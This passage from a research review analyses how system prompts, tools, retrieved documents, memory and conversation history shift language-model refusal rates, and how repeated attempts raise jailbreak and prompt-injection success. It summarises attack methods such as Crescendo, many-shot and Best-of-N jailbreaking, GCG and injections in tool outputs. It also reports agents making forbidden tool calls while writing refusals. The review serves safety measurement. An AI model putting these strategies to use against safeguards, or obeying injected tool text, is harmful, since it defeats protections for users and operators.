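This is good evidence that a persona signal can control refusal in these two models, but weaker evidence that ordinary system prompts work the same way, because Zhong and Li changed the models' internal numbers directly and by a large amount. More than half of Llama's altered responses were incoherent or only partly harmful. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt injection, gives another reason for caution. A probe could tell instructions from data in an agent's hidden states, but changing those states reduced attacks only when the change was made at certain positions, such as the injected text and the point just before the agent acted.

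### Tools and system prompts in agents

An agent is a model that can call tools, for example to query a database or send money. The tool descriptions are part of the model's context, and they can make it refuse less often even when nobody has asked it to use the tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful tasks in several settings. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the tasks as an ordinary chatbot and 96% with a system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools. With the tools visible, it refused 55% when instructed to answer in prose and 10% when instructed to act. All eight models refused less often when told to act than in chat, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points.

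Part of the gap may be due to scoring, since a judge model read the chat responses while software checked the others for the relevant tool calls. But the refusals also differed in how easily an attack could break them. On requests that Llama 3.1 70B refused in both settings, 40 steps of GCG (the attack that optimises a string of added characters) broke all of the refusals to use tools and none of the refusals in chat.

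When tools were present, a probe could still detect from the hidden states whether a request was harmful, but Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models needed a stronger harm signal before they refused. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied a refusal signal in five open models. A weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. Restoring the signal to its plain-chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of the prevented cases the model made no tool call, so the signal explains only part of the failure.

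The wording of the system prompt also matters for agents, including those built on much stronger models than the ones Park and colleagues tested. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models from February 2026 in simulated workplaces such as a bank and a pharmaceutical company. The user requested data they were not allowed to have, often with a jailbreak. A neutral system prompt told the model to use its tools to help the user. A second version added a reminder to check authorisation, and a third encouraged the model to call tools proactively. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call, so higher is safer.

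| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Much of the difference between models came from how often they used tools at all. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called no tool in 74% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in only 7%. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek surprisingly improved when told to use tools because it made fewer calls under that prompt, for reasons Cartagena and Teixeira could not identify.

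A written refusal also did not reliably mean that the agent had done nothing wrong. When GPT-5.2 had the prompt that encouraged tool use, 211 of its 266 written refusals came with a forbidden tool call in the same run. A test that checks only the final message would count those runs as safe.

Safety reminders helped all six models in that experiment, but they aren't always reliable. Gupta and colleagues measured how often models made unsafe tool calls on requests they had refused in chat. A reminder cut this rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests agents connected to outside services, found that a safety prompt lowered the ASR for seven of nine proprietary models and raised it for all four open ones. The kind of attack may explain some of these conflicting results. In that benchmark, the prompt raised the ASR when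 the attack relied on tools with overlapping functions, because a general warning does little to help the model choose between them.

### Retrieved documents

Many applications search a collection of documents and put the results in the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that this can make a model less safe. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time with documents that a classifier had labelled safe. In some cases, the model used harmless information from the documents in a harmful way.

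That experiment left open whether the content of the documents or the extra length was responsible. To separate the two, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, wrote harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They put these questions to five open models with no documents, an article containing the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, or random articles. Every model had its highest share of harmful responses when the answer was present. Articles on the same topic without the answer raised the share clearly for Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly for Phi-4, but not for the other three models.

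Random articles gave the lowest rates, so added length alone did not weaken these models. A model given documents may decline because they don't contain the answer, so the low rates don't show that irrelevant text strengthens refusals. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that testers should count such responses separately from unwillingness to help. Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered 15.9% of the harmful questions with no documents, 2.3% with random ones and 82.9% with documents that contained the answer. The same application could therefore look safe or unsafe depending on what its search returns.

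### Stored memory

Some assistants store facts about a user and retrieve them in later sessions. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless memories, such as hobbies and work routines, affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. They combined five models with five memory systems and retrieved three memories per request. The requests came from public test sets and used no jailbreaks. The attack success rate rose in all 25 combinations.

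| Model | No memory | With memory (range over five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to "intent legitimation", in which a memory supplies an innocent-looking reason for the request. In their example, the assistant remembers that a user hikes and treats a dangerous question about fire as one about campfires. To test this explanation, they added conversations on a single theme, such as loneliness or money trouble. GPT-4o's attack success rate rose mainly for harmful requests related to the theme and stayed level or fell for others. As with retrieved documents, relevance to the request mattered more than the amount of text.

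Unlike the personality prompts, memory raised the failure rate on plain requests. But the test sets differ, and GPT-4o already failed on 14.5% of the requests in the memory test without any memory, so many of them were probably close to the balance point. On AdvBench, the source of Park and colleagues' requests, one user's memories raised the attack success rate only from 1.4% to 5.8%.

### Tool outputs and long inputs

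An agent reads the output of each tool before it decides what to do next, so its context changes as it works. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text refused harmful requests less reliably when they used tools, on all three benchmarks tested. One proposed reason is that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool outputs pile up. Repeating the original request and image just before the final response restored some of the lost refusals, which supports this explanation.

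Tool outputs can also carry a prompt injection, and its position affects whether the agent reads it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested an injection in one tool output at a time, with 20 scenarios per position. Against GPT-4o mini, the injection succeeded 60% of the time in the first output, 20% in the second, 10% in the third, and never in the fourth or fifth. The agent had usually finished its task before reaching the later outputs. Among runs that reached the injection, the agent followed it in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. These samples are too small to show whether a later position makes the agent more resistant. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the injections, partly because it often made few tool calls or none.

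Twenty scenarios without a successful attack are also compatible with a failure probability of several percent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by researchers from Gray Swan AI, Meta and other organisations, describes a much larger public competition in which participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models acting as agents. Every model failed at least sometimes, and the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because participants wrote their own injections, these rates indicate the scale of the risk but not the effect of any one part of the context.

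The length of the surrounding text alone has no consistent effect on refusal. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high throughout. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of the tasks without padding and far fewer at 200,000 tokens. The paper's abstract gives that final rate as about 10%, but its results section gives it as about half the starting rate.

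Grok 4 Fast refused less often at that length, but it was no more useful to an attacker because its score on harmless tasks had also fallen to zero. GPT-4.1 nano refused more often, but this is doubtful evidence of safety because its performance on harmless tasks halved. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its refusals. They also found a few delayed refusals, in which the agent started the task and may have called tools before declining.

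## How do earlier turns of a conversation change the odds?

A developer writes the system prompt before a conversation starts, but the rest of the context grows with every turn. Each of the model's replies becomes part of the input for the next, so a chance difference in an early reply can change the odds that later prompts break the model.

### A conversation as a branching tree

The possible conversations after one opening message form a tree. Each reply the model might give is a branch, and each branch splits again with every message the user might send next. One attempt follows a single path through it.

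Suppose a model flatly refuses a harmful request on 90% of attempts and, on the other 10%, declines but adds harmless background. The user then asks again. If the chance of a harmful answer is 1% after the flat refusal and 30% after the softer reply, the overall chance at this turn is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. About three-quarters of these failures follow the softer reply, which a tester who ran only a few conversations might never see.

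A longer conversation also gives the model more chances to fail. Let hᵢ be the chance of a first failure at turn i, given that no earlier turn failed. A conversation stays safe through turn t only if it gets past every turn, so

chance of failure by turn t = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

Statisticians call h the hazard and use the same formula to estimate how long patients survive. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies the idea to the turn at which a model first abandons a correct answer under pressure, and *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to the first unsafe reply in ten-turn dialogues.

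Unlike repeated attempts at one prompt, each turn of a conversation starts from a new context, so the hazard (the chance that a turn fails if no earlier turn has) can change from turn to turn. With a constant hazard of 2%, about 18% of conversations fail within ten turns. If the hazard starts at 1% and rises by one point per turn to 10%, about 43% fail. A test that stopped after five turns would find failures in only 14% of these rising-hazard conversations.

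The hazard does not always rise as a conversation continues. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how long models kept waiting instead of eating in a role-play. GPT-4o mini's hazard stayed low almost throughout, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's peaked in the first two or three simulated minutes, and Llama 3.1 8B's peaked early and again after minute 14. The overall hazard can also fall because requests differ in their chance of failure. If half of the requests have a 20% chance of failure at every turn and the other half never fail, the overall hazard is 10% at the first turn but only 2.4% at the tenth, because most of the vulnerable conversations have already failed.

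*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) provides data on how the formula works in practice. Jamil and Schmitt wrote 500 three-message scripts in which a user describes a serious medical problem, says they intend to treat it without a doctor and asks for guidance on medication. The two follow-up messages seek the same guidance in other words. They ran every script on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for a total of 4,000 conversations. A judge model labelled the replies, and its labels agreed with those of two physicians on 94.3% of the replies the physicians checked.

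| Turn | Share of replies that were unsafe | Chance of a first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 63.0% | about 54% |
| 3 | 53.1% | about 17% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the published counts, excluding 31 conversations that opened with a borderline reply. Putting its values into the formula gives 71.6%, which matches the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply. Using the middle column would give 87%, which is too high because many of the unsafe replies at the third turn came from conversations that had already failed. The hazard rose sharply at the second turn and then fell. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a safe third one.

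### Long conversations with a persistent user

Most multi-turn tests stop after a few exchanges. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B, in much longer conversations. Each model received one request for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the harmful aim. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

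Salmani and Lewis measure conversation length by depth, which counts messages from both speakers. The opening request is at depth 0, the model's replies are at odd depths, and the user's later messages are at even depths. So depth 11 is the model's 6th reply, and depth 101 is its 51st.

For the shorter conversations, both sides generated two alternatives at every step, producing a complete binary tree with 2,048 paths at depth 11. Salmani and Lewis built ten such trees for each model and request. A complete tree to depth 101 would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ paths, so for the longer conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths per model and request. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe at each depth.

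| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline began around depth 3 or 4 and slowed afterwards. It appeared in all six combinations, and the drops are probably too large to be due to chance. The starting values are less precise than the later ones because each tree has only two first replies. Ten trees supply 20, so a single reply moves the rate by 5 points. The trees contain every path through the replies drawn, but those replies are a tiny sample of the ones the model could give.

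These rates are per reply, not cumulative. A safe-response rate of 46% at depth 11 means that 54% of the replies at that depth were unsafe, including replies in conversations that had already failed. At least 54% of conversations must therefore have had an unsafe reply by that point. For Gemma 4 and the medical request, at least 85% of the long conversations contained an unsafe reply.

### Whether length is the cause

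The number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own earlier replies all increase together, so Salmani and Lewis do not claim that a long conversation wears down a model's refusals. The simulated user also reads each reply before writing the next message, so it might be finding better ways to ask rather than weakening the model.

Salmani and Lewis tried to separate these explanations by running the classifier on the user's messages too. After depths of about 30 to 40, the classifier usually rated at least half of the user's messages safe, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. This is some evidence that the history matters, not just the latest message. But a message can look harmless and still have a harmful aim, for example by asking for the next step of something already under discussion.

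The classifier that labelled every reply is another weak point. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a hostile conversation may influence how it scores the latest reply, so part of the decline could come from stricter labelling. As an initial check, they compared scores with and without the full conversation, but they didn't use human reviewers or a different classifier. The test also covers only two requests, so it shows that a steep decline can happen but not how common it is.

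Jamil and Schmitt fixed every user message in advance, so the user could not adapt, but their results still do not isolate the effect of history. The follow-up messages differed from the opening request, often taking an educational or hypothetical form. The history also changed what counted as a failure. A question about the usual dose of a drug is ordinary on its own, but answering it counted as unsafe if the answer helped the user carry out their declared plan. The rise from 26% to 63% may therefore be partly due to models answering innocent-looking questions rather than becoming less likely to refuse the same request.

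An adapting user also complicates the results of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which reports 810 conversations of up to ten turns between nine chatbots and simulated users with mental-health problems. On average, concerning behaviour increased with the number of turns, but individual conversations followed four patterns: little risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation, and a rise followed by recovery. A conversation stopped once the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, which tends to put high scores at the end and may explain part of the average rise. Intervening at early points of escalation reduced the concerning behaviour, which is stronger evidence that earlier turns matter.

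### Changing only the history

A cleaner experiment keeps the final message identical and changes only the earlier turns. The tester samples many replies to each version of the conversation and compares the failure rates. A difference too large to be chance must then come from the earlier turns.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used this design on nine commercial models. Each of 60 final requests asked for a negative opinion about a type of real institution. The request either opened the conversation, followed a harmless factual question on the same topic that the model had answered, or followed a larger, more extreme version of itself that the model had usually refused. Jordan ran each request ten times per condition and counted a reply as compliant only if two judge models agreed. The table shows compliance rates for six of the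 nine models.

| Model | No history | After a harmless question | After a larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The harmless exchange lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points overall. This is good evidence that an extra turn doesn't always weaken refusals. But the requests were mild, and one exchange is far shorter than the conversations Salmani and Lewis studied.

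*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a small test that placed a related harmless question and its answer before each clearly harmful request. The share of requests for which a refusal signal inside the model passed a threshold fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%. The test measured the signal and not the model's answers, so it suggests, but doesn't prove, that one harmless exchange has little effect on whether the model refuses such requests.

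A good assistant should sometimes change its answer because of what the user said earlier. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studied well-meaning users with everyday tasks. In one example, a user prepares raw chicken on a board and later asks to cut vegetables on it, without confirming that the board is clean. A history-swap test kept the final request, the images and the earlier replies fixed, and edited one earlier user message to either leave a hazard in place or remove it. GPT-6 Sol went ahead with the task in 17.2% of cases when the hazard was present and 85.0% when it was gone. The rates for Claude Opus 5.5 were 3.3% and 73.3%. A model that ignored the history would have either missed the danger or refused harmless requests.

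Deng and colleagues also tested whether information is harder for a model to use when it is spread over several turns. They combined all of the user's messages and images into a single request, which also removed the model's own earlier replies. Across 16 models, the change in the share of cases handled safely ranged from a fall of 10.8 points to a rise of 6.5, with no consistent direction. Dividing the information among several turns was therefore not a general cause of failure in these everyday tasks.

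Attack conversations gave a different result in the history-swap test in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Models complied less often with the same final message when the earlier turns were shuffled or cut short, so the order and content of those turns can contribute to a failure. However, Li and colleagues had built these histories to make the model comply, so almost any disruption might be expected to reduce compliance. The result does not show that ordinary histories have the same effect.

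Some of the history in a successful attack is also unnecessary. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took automated attacks of up to five turns, removed the earliest user messages and ran the rest in a new conversation with fresh replies from the model. On average, about half of the messages were enough to reach the same result. This suggests that many early turns helped the attacker discover what to ask but did little to change the model's later behaviour. The share of messages needed may be somewhat higher, because Wei and colleagues looked for the shortest version that worked, and a short version can sometimes work by luck when replies are sampled.

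### When an earlier refusal makes the next one more likely

An earlier refusal in the conversation can make a model more likely to refuse again, because language models tend to continue patterns in their context. In the two-token example, suppose an earlier refusal increases the refusal token's lead from 4 to 6. At a temperature of 1, the chance of compliance then falls from 1.8% to 0.25%.

When Li and colleagues inserted refusals into their attack histories, compliance with the unchanged final message fell wherever they put the refusal, and it fell most when the refusal came late or replaced the opening exchange. Jordan also cites work by Singhania and colleagues (2025) on multilingual attacks, in which the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the first reply was a refusal. That comparison is weaker evidence that the refusal itself caused the drop, because the requests a model refuses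 at first are probably the ones it would have kept refusing anyway.

The effect differs between models. Jordan tested a history in which the model had refused an unrelated request, which significantly lowered compliance on five of the nine models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points. But it raised compliance by 16.8 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 points on Claude Opus 4.5. Compliance rose further on both when the model had instead refused a larger version of the same request, as the table shows.

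Jordan suggests that a model tries to stay consistent with the scope of its own refusal. A model that has refused to rank every institution of some type as objective fact can still offer one opinion without contradicting itself, but a refusal to provide instructions also covers a smaller set of those instructions. Consistent with this explanation, Jordan found no significant increase in any model's compliance after it refused a larger version of a request from public test sets. The models had sometimes refused these requests, which were mostly for usable content such as instructions or code. Claude Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often after refusing the larger version. The unusual results on opinion questions are therefore not evidence that a refusal makes these models easier to exploit for dangerous information.

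An earlier refusal also gives only limited protection. In Jamil and Schmitt's test, more than half of the conversations with a safe first reply had an unsafe second one. The history-swap tests keep the final message fixed, but a real user can reword it, and the new wording may affect the reply more than the earlier refusal does.

### Multi-turn attacks on older and newer models

In 2024, researchers described two well-known ways to exploit a long context. Crescendo, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, moves gradually from innocent requests toward a harmful one. Many-shot jailbreaking, by Anil and colleagues, fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. These examples can all be in one message, so an attack can exploit accumulated context without a real conversation.

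Multi-turn attacks exposed weaknesses that many single-prompt tests had missed. In results that Li and colleagues collected for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), the single-prompt methods GCG and PAIR each succeeded on 3% of requests, while the multi-turn method Crescendo succeeded on 50%. X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn method from 2025, succeeded on 67.9%. But another multi-turn method succeeded on only 3.4%, and one single-prompt method on 39.5%, so using several turns does not guarantee a stronger attack. *MT-JailBench* (2026) adds that a higher success rate may come from better prompts, better decisions about what to try next or a larger search.

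Some newer models resist these attacks much better. Wei and colleagues ran X-Teaming for five turns on 159 harmful requests. It succeeded on 80.5% of them against Llama 3.3 70B, 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, 23.9% against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 13.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Li and colleagues list a success rate of 94.3% against GPT-4o, though with a different selection of requests.

Wei and colleagues then continued the unsuccessful conversations for five more turns. The share of requests for which the attack succeeded rose from 14% to 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 47% to 54.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The extra turns therefore broke the model on about 10% and 15% of the remaining requests. These rates are lower than in the first five turns, probably because the attacks had already succeeded on the easiest requests, but a five-turn test would still have missed many successful attacks.

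Harmful compliance rates can differ widely between a single decision and a sustained attack, even for models from 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models acting as agents in two tests. One test places the agent at a fixed point where the next step would be harmful. In the other, a simulated malicious user starts with a legitimate task, then introduces a harmful goal and adapts over up to 15 turns. The table gives the rates for five of the models.

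| Model | Single decision | Up to 15 turns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Beam | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.6% | 52.7% |

Part of this gap comes from the number of chances to fail. Over 15 turns, a constant failure rate of just over 1% per turn is enough to produce Beam's 14.5%. But at 0.9% per turn, GPT-OSS-120B would fail in about 13% of conversations, not 47%, so the number of chances doesn't explain the whole gap. The adapting user and the accumulated history may both contribute to the rest, but the comparison cannot separate their effects because the two tests use different scenarios. The tests also score failure differently. In the longer one, a single practical step toward the harmful goal can count as a failure even if the agent refuses later.

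## How fast does the risk grow when an attempt can be repeated?

Each turn of a conversation changes the context, and with it the chance of failure. An attacker can also send the same prompt in a new session as often as they like. The context is then the same each time, and the total risk depends on the chance of failure on each attempt and the number of attempts.

### The formula for repeated attempts

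The formula for a conversation of several turns becomes simpler when every attempt has the same failure probability, p. If the outcome of one attempt has no effect on the next, N attempts are all safe with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore

chance of at least one failure in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. When N × p is small, the risk over N attempts is roughly N × p, so ten attempts carry about ten times the risk of one. The first failure comes on average at attempt 1/p, which here is the 100th. Halving p doubles the average number of attempts an attacker needs.

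The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that p is the same for each one. Sending the same prompt in new sessions with new random seeds normally meets both conditions. The formula also applies when an attacker makes a new random change to the prompt each time, in which case p is the average chance of success over all possible changes. It doesn't apply when the attacker learns from earlier attempts, or when the system gives the same response every time.

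### Why the average failure probability is not enough

Tests usually cover many requests, each with its own failure probability. ASR@N, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define it, is the expected share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If request i has failure probability pᵢ, then

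ASR@N = the average over all requests of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N

Nguyen and colleagues point out that putting the average failure probability into the formula generally gives a different answer. The table shows three imaginary systems that each have an ASR of 1% on one attempt.

| Failure probabilities | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
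| 10% for a tenth of requests, 0 for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% for one request in a hundred, 0 for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Testing each request once can't distinguish a system that has a 1% chance of failing on every request from one that always fails on one request out of a hundred and never on the others. A patient attacker can eventually get an answer to any request from the first system. Retrying gains the attacker nothing against the second, and its developer has a single reproducible fault to fix.

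If each request's failure probability stays fixed across attempts, ASR@N lies between ASR@1, when each request fails either always or never, and 1 − (1 − ASR@1)^N, when every request has the same failure probability. For a given average, unequal probabilities lower ASR@N because extra risk matters less on a request that repeated attempts would probably break anyway. In the table, the range at 100 attempts is 1% to 63%.

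The number of attempts can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1 mini, a method that makes random changes to the request had a lower success rate on a single attempt (ASR@1) than ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. This can happen when one method has a small chance of success on many requests and the other has a large chance on a few.

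Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal on Vicuna 7B, a small open model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while another attack, DeepInception, succeeded on 32% with one response per request. When both could use at most five responses per request, DeepInception reached 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. This limit also left the rewriting attack with one starting point instead of five, so the number of responses may not explain the whole drop.

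### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, 2024) introduced the standard way of measuring success against the number of attempts. They repeated each of 159 harmful requests, with small random changes to the text each time, until the model gave a harmful response or they reached 10,000 attempts. They also read every apparent success themselves, because a judge's rare errors add up over thousands of attempts.

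A single attempt with the original wording succeeded on 0.6% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the prompt was altered for each attempt, at least one attempt succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 tries and on 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, the figures were 50% and 89%. Against Gemini 1.5 Pro, a single attempt with the original wording succeeded on none of the requests, and 10,000 altered attempts succeeded on 50%.

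These results are consistent with failure probabilities that vary widely between requests. If every request had been equally easy to break, an ASR of 41% after 100 attempts would mean that each attempt had about a 0.53% chance of success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then have failed on more than 99% of requests within 1,000 attempts, but 22% of requests were still unbroken after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted a curve to this slower growth to forecast the ASR after more attempts.

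Altering the prompt between attempts raised the success rate much more than repeating it unchanged. Over 500 attempts, altered prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as unaltered ones, depending on the model. At temperature 0, repeating an unaltered request gained very little because the responses were nearly the same each time. Altered prompts still worked at that setting, and their attack success rate after 10,000 attempts was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 for Claude 3 Opus, though it was 27.7 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore makes plain retries much less useful but gives less protection against an attacker who varies the prompt.

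Plain retries can still succeed against a weaker model. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of their 50 unchanged requests, which raised the ASR on Llama 2-7B from zero to 50% under the strictest of their three judging methods. The other two methods gave 80% and 100%. None of the eight jailbreaks in their main experiment had exceeded 30% on this model under the strictest method, but the comparison favours plain retries because most of the jailbreaks had far fewer responses per request.

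The zero in the baseline test is compatible with this result. If every request had a 0.69% probability of failure on each attempt, the ASR after 100 attempts would be 50%, but a test with one attempt on each of the 50 requests would find no failures about 71% of the time. The real probabilities almost certainly differed between requests, and the ASR alone doesn't show by how much.

### Any success and every success

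A prompt with a failure probability of 30% has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only about a 0.0006% chance of succeeding all ten times. The chance that every attempt succeeds is p^N, which shrinks as N grows. Three questions therefore need three different numbers:

- How often does an attempt succeed? This is p for one prompt, or its average over many.
- Does at least one of N attempts succeed? This measures a defender's exposure to an attacker who can retry.
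- Do all N attempts succeed? This measures how reliable an attack is, which matters to someone who has only one chance to use it.

The successful prompts that Hughes and colleagues found often failed when they were sent again. Over another 100 tries at a temperature of 1, each text prompt produced a harmful response about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is enough for an attacker who wants one harmful answer, because they already have it when the search finds a successful prompt. Monteuuis and colleagues use a stricter standard and count a prompt as a jailbreak only if it succeeds in all of several evaluations. This helps in deciding whether a published attack is reliable, but it understates what a persistent attacker can do.

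A single percentage can leave readers unsure what was measured. Anthropic's article about the Claude browser extension describes an attacker that gets 100 attempts in each test environment, but defines the attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage of attacks. It reports an ASR of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, which a reader could mistake for the chance that 100 attempts will break into an environment. If every attempt had the same 1.4% chance, the attacker would succeed in about 76% of environments. If the attacks always worked in a few environments and never in the others, the attacker would succeed in 1.4% of environments.

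Reporting only whether any attempt succeeded can hide differences between models when each faces many attempts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, helped analyse the large prompt-injection competition run by Gray Swan. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* lists among its key findings that all 13 models failed at least once. But each model faced more than 19,000 attempts on average, so even one with a 0.1% chance of failing per attempt would almost certainly have failed at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded is more useful for comparing the models.

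### Repeated prompt injections against agents

CAISI's *Technical Blog*, first released in January 2025, describes an evaluation of agents powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent encounters a planted instruction while doing a legitimate task. The average success rate across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, was 57%, and it rose to 80% after 25 attempts at each attack.

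The tasks behind this average had very different success rates. Running a malicious script, which could enable many other attacks, had a high success rate, while stealing a large amount of data had a low one. Retrying also changed the rates of some tasks more than others. CAISI concludes that tests should allow several attempts wherever an attacker could easily retry. It also found that better attacks can raise the success rate more than retries do. In a separate experiment, new injections written for this model raised the rate from 11% to 81%.

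Developers have since begun to publish results by number of attempts in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for that model, and VentureBeat gives those for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a graphical interface. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers coding and computer-use agents, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers a benchmark of injections collected by Gray Swan. All the figures in the table are for models without safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection, except those for Claude Opus 4.5, because The Decoder's report does not separate results with and without such safeguards. The fourth column applies the formula, assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success.

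| Test | One attempt | N | Predicted if p were uniform | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40) |
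| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% (1 of 14) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The reported figure is lower than the prediction in every row, as expected when some scenarios are harder to attack than others. The gap is small for 10 or 15 attempts and large for 100 or 200. By then the attacker has broken most of the vulnerable scenarios, and further attempts go mainly to scenarios where attacks rarely or never succeed.

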